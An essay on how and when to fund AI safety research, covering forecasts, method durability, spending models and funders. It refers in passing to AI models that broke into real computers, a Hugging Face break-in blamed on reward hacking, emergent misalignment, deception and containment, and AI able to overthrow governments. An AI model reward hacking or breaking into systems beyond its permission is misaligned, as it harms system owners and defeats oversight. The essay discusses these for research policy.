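Modified nucleosides took 15 years to find an emergency use, and the bacterium behind Taq polymerase took about 20. By many forecasts made in late 2026, AI safety research has much less time. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has gathered several of these, including those of the AI forecasters Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) and that of Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and recently joined its board, in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). Patel explains his own forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026).

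| Forecaster | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Christiano | A 1 in 3 chance, within a year, of AI able to overthrow the government, if nothing slows development |
| Kokotajlo | More than a 50% chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029 |
| Patel | AI as good as the best AI researchers within a couple of years, and as the best experts in every field by 2030 |
| Erdil | About a 20% chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029; full automation most likely around 2040 (median) |

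Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but he changed his mind in about three months. Forecasts that change this quickly are a poor basis for an exact deadline, but a funder can still consider how a project would fare under each one.

Suppose a project would return 1.8 times its cost, on average, if it always finished before the emergency. It is then worth funding only if it has at least a 56 percent chance (1/1.8) of finishing in time. Under Erdil's median forecast of 2040, a ten-year project has at least an even chance, which is close to that threshold. Under Kokotajlo's forecast, even a three-year project falls below it. Of the medical discoveries, only the stabilized spike went from publication to emergency use in about four years.

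If people keep control of the first very capable AI systems, the emergency could last for years, as AIDS did, and slow safety research could still help. If the first serious failure is one people can't recover from, research finished afterwards will be of no use. A funder who can't tell which will happen has reason to prefer projects that produce something usable every year or two over those that are useful only when complete.

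### Whether methods carry over to new models

The T7 enzyme copies DNA today exactly as it did in 1970, but AI developers keep redesigning the systems that safety researchers study. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance each year that a redesign makes a safety method useless. The method then has a 33 percent chance (0.8⁵) of still working after five years and an 11 percent chance after ten. If the yearly chance were 5 percent, the method would have a 60 percent chance of lasting ten years.

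Nobody has measured these rates. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives some reason for optimism. It notes that all current frontier models use the Transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, so methods that depend only on that design have lasted fairly long. But training has changed much faster, and some valuable methods depend on how developers train their models. For example, investigators of the 2026 incidents relied on the models' written reasoning. In July 2025, a large group of researchers from several companies and institutes warned that developers could lose this written reasoning by building models that reason in numbers instead of words.

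A grant application might usefully explain what the work would reveal about a different kind of model. Interpretability research on one particular model would reveal little about other kinds. Agent foundations could in principle reveal a lot, although its theorems do not yet apply to the models people build.

### Hazards that already have names

The case for undirected research is strongest when nobody can foresee the emergency, but researchers have foreseen many AI hazards. In 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues listed five in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*: harmful side effects, reward hacking, poor supervision of work that people cannot check closely, damage caused by exploration, and failure in unfamiliar conditions. Ten years later OpenAI gave reward hacking as a main part of its explanation for its models' break-in at Hugging Face.

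In the earlier worked example, a project needed about a 22 percent chance of being what the emergency required. Unlike a typical project in pure mathematics, a project on reward hacking could plausibly have met that threshold in 2016. As with Graham's work on coronaviruses, this favours research on a whole family of failures.

However, two facts count against directing all research at known hazards. Researchers had known about reward hacking for a decade without solving it, so the missing knowledge may lie somewhere nobody thought to look. And no list of hazards included emergent misalignment before 2025. Both are reasons to let researchers follow a surprising result away from the hazard named in their grant. They are much weaker reasons to fund work unrelated to AI, because the useful ideas from outside the field, such as the vision research behind sparse autoencoders, were published for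 other reasons and probably had substitutes.

### When AI does much of the research

Early research is worth less if somebody can do it quickly once the emergency begins, and AI may soon make research very quick. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

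Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speed-up, which would put progress without AI's help at about 1.2 times the old rate. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that METR's overall estimate drops from about 2 to 1.4 if the analysis includes other developers' models. Outsiders cannot check the central conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

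Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude, under human supervision, led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

One experiment bears directly on safety. The problem was whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score is the share of a gap that the method closes:

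(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

The performance gap is the difference between the weak supervisor working alone and the strong model after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week. Anthropic then gave the problem to a group of Claude agents, which closed 97 percent of the gap in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. If all safety research were like this, a funder could sensibly wait until the emergency to fund most of it.

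But the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to the large models that Anthropic sells, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. Both the problem and the measure came from a paper that OpenAI researchers published in December 2023. The agents were fast because somebody had already turned a vague worry into a task with a score, and a stock of earlier research can supply such tasks. Such research may become less important. In another test, Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction and asked its models for a better next step. Its best model in November 2025 beat the human choice 51 percent of the time, and its best in April 2026 did so 64 percent. The test favours the models because it includes only human mistakes, but it suggests that they are also getting better at choosing what to do.

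Whether AI makes earlier safety research more or less valuable depends on whether it speeds up safety research more than the rest of AI research. If AI makes safety research ten times as fast, a five-year head start shrinks to six months. But if it also makes the rest of AI research ten times as fast, models advance as far in those six months as they would otherwise have done in five years, so the head start protects against as much new capability as before. METR's finding concerns tasks with clear answers. Making a model score higher is often such a task, while judging whether it is trustworthy often is not, so automation may well speed up capability research more and make earlier safety research more valuable.

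Christiano thinks that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and Patel reports that the hope is for AI systems to find the solution themselves during a period of very rapid progress. People would then have to check safety research done by systems whose safety is in doubt. They would need to have tests that do not rely on a model's own claims, and researchers who understand those tests, before that period begins. Postponing routine experiments until AI systems can run them is therefore safer than postponing work on ways to check those systems.

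### Safety research that speeds up AI

Safety research can make AI more powerful, whereas a better vaccine does not help a virus spread. The best-known example of such research is learning from human feedback, which Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published in 2017. They wanted to train systems towards goals that nobody can write as a formula.

1. The system produces two pieces of behaviour, A and B, and a person picks the better one.
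2. A second network learns to give each a score, *r*, so that the predicted chance of a person preferring A is 1 / (1 + e^(*r*(B) − *r*(A))).
3. The system then trains to earn high scores from the second network.

A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 such choices. In 2022 OpenAI applied the method to language models. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to those of the ordinary GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT, which used the same method, came out that November and set off a commercial race.

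The research made models more helpful, less offensive and much easier to sell. Christiano argued in 2023 that the early work had done more good than harm, partly because companies could have got most of the commercial benefit by training models on examples of good answers. That is plausible, since Google had published a version of this simpler approach in 2021. The research may therefore have brought useful chatbots forward by months instead of years.

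Safety research can also do harm if it leads a company to release a dangerous system it would otherwise have held back. Suppose a company would release a system if it thought the chance of catastrophe was below 5 percent, while society would want that chance below 0.1 percent. Research that cuts the risk from 8 percent to 4 percent then leads the company to release the system, and the world's risk rises from zero to 4 percent. If the company was going to release the system anyway, the same research halves the risk. The second case looks closer to the present situation, with several companies competing, but the first shows why safety research works best alongside rules on what companies may release.

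Clancy's argument that the same scientific progress brings both benefits and dangers therefore applies more strongly to AI safety research than to science in general. A funder can reduce the danger by favouring work that does less to make models capable, such as detecting deception or testing containment. Some danger will remain, because researchers often cannot tell beforehand which findings will help build stronger systems.

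### Arguments about timing

Some critics would delay funding until the technology is clearer. A hundred times more research on the rule-based AI of thirty years ago would probably have revealed little about language models. If nobody knows what kind of system will become dangerous, a small grant made once its design is known might achieve more than a much larger one made today. This is the quasi-option argument for delay, and it was a strong objection to MIRI's programme in 2000. It is weaker in 2026, because models that companies had already built broke into real computers, and researchers can study that behaviour in those models.

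A funder who waits must also be able to tell when to start spending. Anthropic has an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its models as of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. If experts with inside access cannot agree on whether the threshold has been crossed, a funder outside the company is unlikely to time its spending well.

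Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, offers a formal reason to start early. In his model a company divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers, at first in shares of 50, 5 and 45 percent. Over 18 months its AI advances from automating programmers' work to surpassing top experts. The danger grows with capability, and safety knowledge scales down all the danger that comes later. A unit of knowledge bought early therefore protects more than the same unit bought late. If *H* is the hazard added up over the whole period, the chance of catastrophe is

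*P* = 1 − e^(−*H*)

Gan tests a policy that moves computing power from customers to safety, most heavily near the start. Customers lose about two months' service. The policy reduces *P* from 75 percent to 51 percent, or from 25 percent to 14 percent if the initial danger is lower. Solving for *H* shows that it roughly halves the hazard in both cases. These numbers follow from a scenario, and Gan does not present them as estimates of the real danger. The more useful result is that a regulator who fixes the safety share before knowing how well safety research works loses little by doing so, unless the safety work also advances capability. In Gan's model, the case for waiting therefore depends largely on this spillover.

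Another argument, which circulated among safety researchers after the Hugging Face incident, is that extra funding may change very little. Companies pay for safety work that protects their brand and keeps them out of court. If a company would have spent 100 on monitoring and a donor supplies 10 of it, the company can spend 90 and put the other 10 into building stronger models. Society's reaction to incidents has a similar offsetting effect. An alarming incident leads companies and governments to do more safety work, which makes incidents rarer. Concern then fades, and they do less. A donor who prevents a small incident may therefore do little more than prevent the safety work it would have prompted.

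The rise and fall of NIH money for coronavirus vaccines fits this description. But that history is also the best reply to the argument, because funding settled at a level too low for what came next. The thermostat works only if each warning is survivable and leaves time to respond, and the fear about AI is that one warning will not be survivable. The argument also does not apply to work that no company would pay for and that does nothing to hide today's problems, such as ambitious theory or ways to verify a treaty. If the argument is right, donors have more reason to fund long-term research and less reason to fund ordinary product safety.

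Supporters sometimes add that a funder should keep a doubtful programme going because research is easier to stop than to start. Critics reply that a programme becomes very hard to stop once people earn their living from it, especially if only those people can judge it. Both have happened in medicine, where the Virus Cancer Program's renewals were almost automatic and Chanda's antiviral grant ended suddenly. Governments can clearly stop research when they want to, and restarting it is slow because skilled teams are lost. The critics are right that a small field is hard to judge from outside, which is a reason for fixed terms and reviewers who do not depend on the same money.

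### How much to spend

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has made the best-known estimate of what it would be worth paying to reduce the risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, imagines a single danger of extinction at the end of a decade, which spending in the meantime can reduce. If *s* is the share of income to spend, the best choice satisfies

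*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage fall in the risk for each 1 percent rise in spending. US agencies value a life at about $10 million, or 180 times what an average American consumes in a year. With a risk of 1 percent and an effectiveness of 0.01, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 percent. The full model lets effectiveness vary with spending. In the baseline, spending can remove at most half of the risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of the total risk.

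| Assumption | Best spending, as a share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The best share of GDP to spend averaged 8.1 percent, and it was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of runs. In a third of runs it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it. Gilson (2026), in an interview with Jones for Stanford's business school, puts 1 percent of US GDP at more than 310 billion dollars a year.

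These shares look too high on Jones's own assumptions. In the baseline, people give up 15.8 percent of their income for ten years, which is about $134,000 each at Jones's GDP per person of $85,000. In return, the risk falls from 1 percent to 0.67 percent, which is worth about $33,000 to someone whose life is valued at $10 million. The likely reason is that the model compares a benefit measured in years of income with a cost measured as a share of a ten-year period.

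A direct calculation avoids the problem. Jones values the life that remains after the decade at about 120 years of consumption. The return on the first dollar is then

−ln(1 − 0.5) × 0.005 × 120 ≈ 0.42

where 0.005 is the removable risk. A dollar brings back 42 cents, so the best baseline spending would be zero. The return rises to about 1.25 dollars if one future generation counts, and to about 2 dollars if the risk is 5 percent, which is near the median answer in a large survey of AI researchers that Jones cites. The case for spending survives, but it needs a higher risk, some concern for the future, or a better opinion of what the money can do.

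That last assumption matters most and has the least evidence behind it. Jones's baseline implies that a billion dollars reduces the risk by about one part in nine million. At 10 million dollars a life, saving 340 million Americans would be worth 3.4 quadrillion dollars, so a billion pays for itself if it reduces the risk by one part in 3.4 million. The first billion in a small field could easily do that, since it would pay for the most promising work. By the three-hundredth billion, it might be hard to find competent people to hire. Jones's estimate also covers every way of reducing the risk, including slower development, so it isn't a budget for research.

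Other economists reach similar conclusions with different arguments. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) find that even at a very low estimate of the risk, society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of consumption each year to avoid it. They infer that safety research is colossally underfunded, but their figure is what society should give up to eliminate the risk completely, which no research programme can promise. In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending on catastrophes, without giving special weight to the distant future. These arguments support spending more than governments do now, but they don't establish how much.

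### Who pays

Actual programmes are tiny by comparison. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and charities. By February 2026 the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and its first 60 projects had been chosen. The project offers grants of £50,000 to £1 million and invites people from fields such as complexity theory, game theory and cognitive science.

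Coefficient Giving, the foundation known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is the largest charitable funder of AI safety research. In February 2025 it invited proposals in 21 areas of technical safety research, with about 40 million dollars available. Applicants began with a 300-word outline. Most of the areas concerned experiments on language models, but the list also included theory and new approaches to aligning superintelligence.

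The US National Science Foundation, which paid for Brock's trip to the hot springs, started a $20 million programme on safe learning systems in 2023, partly funded by Open Philanthropy. In 2025 it committed $75 million to open AI models for scientists, which safety researchers can also examine. Its ordinary grants leave the most room for undirected work, since a mathematician can apply without mentioning any danger. These grants also depend on political support. The Trump administration proposed cutting the agency's budget by more than half for fiscal year 2026, although Congress rejected most of the cut.

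| Funder | Programme | Amount | Room for undirected work |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute and partners | Alignment Project | £27 million | Theory from many fields, if it bears on alignment |
| Coefficient Giving | 2025 call for technical research | About $40 million | Some theory among 21 chosen areas |
| National Science Foundation | Safe learning systems | $20 million | Little in this programme, much in ordinary grants |
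| Anthropic | Fellowships of about four months | $3,850 a week each, plus computing | Fellows choose from mentors' projects |

The top three programmes total less than 100 million dollars over several years, or about a three-thousandth of the yearly sum that Gilson reports. The companies also do a great deal of safety research themselves, but outsiders cannot tell how much. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between safety and capability, but the company dropped that part of the assessment midway, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic has since proposed that companies report how they allocate their computing power.

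Company promises have also proved unreliable. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote 20 percent of the computing power it had already secured to aligning superintelligence over the next four years. Ten months later it dissolved the team responsible for the work.

Nearly all of this money is use-inspired or mission-directed by the definitions used for the medical cases, because the funders chose a problem and asked for help with it. That suits a field where most of the hazards have been identified, but it means AI safety has no equivalent of Brock's grant unless we count general funding for mathematics and computer science.

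### Open calls, fellowships and shared tools

An open call lets a funder reach people it has never heard of and change its priorities with every round. The study of NIH grants suggests that reviewers should not be too selective, since lower-ranked projects produced nearly their proportional share of directly linked drugs. But applicants must describe their work in advance, which discourages them from pursuing surprises. A grant of a year or two also gives a new team little time to develop expertise.

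Long fellowships back a person instead of a plan, much as Temin's umbrella grant did. *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), by Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso, compared biologists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute with similarly accomplished scientists on shorter NIH grants. The institute gave five-year appointments and tolerated early failure. The Hughes scientists produced almost twice as many papers in the most-cited 1 percent. They also produced about a third more papers that were cited less than anything they had published before, as one would expect of people taking risks. The study adjusted for past achievements, but the institute may still have picked people with more promise than their records showed.

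A five-year fellowship keeps much of its value even if Kokotajlo's short forecast is right, provided its terms let the fellow change subject and the fellow knows enough about current models to be useful. A fellow, unlike a project, can move to a new problem when the emergency comes, as nuclear physicists moved to radar in Bush's account. Anthropic's four-month fellowships instead train newcomers quickly on problems the company has already chosen, which helps most if time is short.

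Shared tools and data benefit the most people per dollar. Brock, for example, deposited his bacterium in a public collection, and Jeffrey Furman and Scott Stern found in 2011 that researchers cited papers more often after the materials behind them moved into such collections. In AI safety, the AI Security Institute gives away Inspect, its software for testing models, and the National Science Foundation has put 9 million dollars into a service at Northeastern University that lets researchers study the inside of large open models without owning the computers to run them.

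Such tools are useful every day, so people maintain them and know how to use them when something goes wrong. They also help with hazards nobody has identified yet, because a researcher can use the same tool on a new problem. But they can also help people build stronger models, and they have to be adapted to each new generation of AI. Adapting them takes a permanent staff, which the usual two- or three-year grant does not provide.
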